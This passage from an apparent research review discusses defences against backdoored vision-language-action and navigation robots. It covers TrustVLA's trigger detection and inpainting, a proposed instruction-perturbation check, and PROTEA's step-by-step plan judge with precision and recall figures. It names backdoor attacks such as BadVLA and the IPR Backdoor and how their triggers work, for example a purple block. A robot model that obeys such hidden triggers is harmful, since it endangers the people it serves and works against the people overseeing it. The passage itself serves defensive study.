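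TrustVLA then looks for the cause by covering small regions, up to about 6% of the image, that attract unusual attention in the later layers, and checking whether the score returns to normal. If it does, TrustVLA fills in that region to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the model. If no region passes the test, the system switches to a fail-safe response.

In simulated tabletop tasks, TrustVLA detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 runs with *BadVLA* and in all 2,000 with the other attack, which was designed to survive further training. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. TrustVLA reduced the average loss of success from 100% to 7.0% for *BadVLA* and 2.2% for the other attack, whereas compressing the images or adding noise to them made no difference. When a purple block was used as the trigger for a real robot arm, the arm completed each of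 two tasks in only one of 30 attempts without the defence. With the defence, it completed them in 15 and 24 attempts, compared with 17 and 28 when no trigger was present.

Those are the best results for any defence discussed here, but TrustVLA would be hard to apply to navigation agents. It needs clean practice runs in the place where the robot will work, and a navigator often enters buildings it has never seen. It also calculates its evidence from a language model's output layer, which EnvDrop and HAMT lack, so it would suit only navigators built on large models. NAW's noise fills the entire view, which is too much to paint over. If the trigger is a door, as in one version of the IPR Backdoor, painting it out could hide the way to the goal. A fail-safe that stops the robot would also produce the behaviour the IPR Backdoor's attacker wanted.

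STRIP, an older run-time check for image classifiers, changes the input several times and flags it if the output hardly varies. A navigation version could change the instruction instead of the image. At a viewpoint with three exits, a clean agent should choose different exits for different instructions, whereas an agent responding to a marker would keep choosing the same one. No study has tried this, and the check would raise false alarms in corridors, where most instructions lead the same way.

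### Judging the plan instead of the picture

If a robot writes a plan before it moves, defenders can also intervene at the planning stage. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model as a judge. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. The judge then checks the plan one step at a time, using the current state of the room and the earlier steps to classify each step as malicious or harmless. If the step is harmless, a second request to the language model updates the description before the judge checks the next one. Gadget gives the example of throwing away a cardboard box, which is harmless unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. PROTEA can detect this because it tracks where the medicine is.

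The researchers inserted harmful behaviour into household plans, sometimes with five or more harmless steps between the harmful ones, and tested PROTEA on them. They compared it with a simpler check in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught.

| Judge | Whole plan, precision | Whole plan, recall | PROTEA, precision | PROTEA, recall |
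|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three judges, PROTEA's step-by-step method mostly added false alarms. If half the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures imply it flagged about 43% of harmless plans with PROTEA and only 7% with the simpler check. PROTEA did help weaker judges. Phi-4 and Mixtral-8x22B caught only about half of the harmful plans when they read each plan all at once, and considerably more with PROTEA. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may perform better.

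The harmful plans did not come from a backdoored planner, although some of the same researchers had built one in MuTRAP. The plans also contained acts that are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker. Walking into a bedroom, by contrast, is wrong only if the user asked for the kitchen, and PROTEA's algorithm does not give the judge the user's request. Some of the false alarms illustrate this problem, because the judges flagged robots merely for walking towards something in another room.

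A judge for navigation would have to compare the route with the instruction. For EnvDrop or HAMT, it would have to do this while the robot is moving, since these agents don't write a plan. HAMT misses its goal on about a third of unseen R2R routes without any attack, so ordinary mistakes would cause many of the alarms. Stopping the robot might still be the right response to those mistakes, but the owner could not tell from an alarm alone whether the agent had a backdoor or had got lost.
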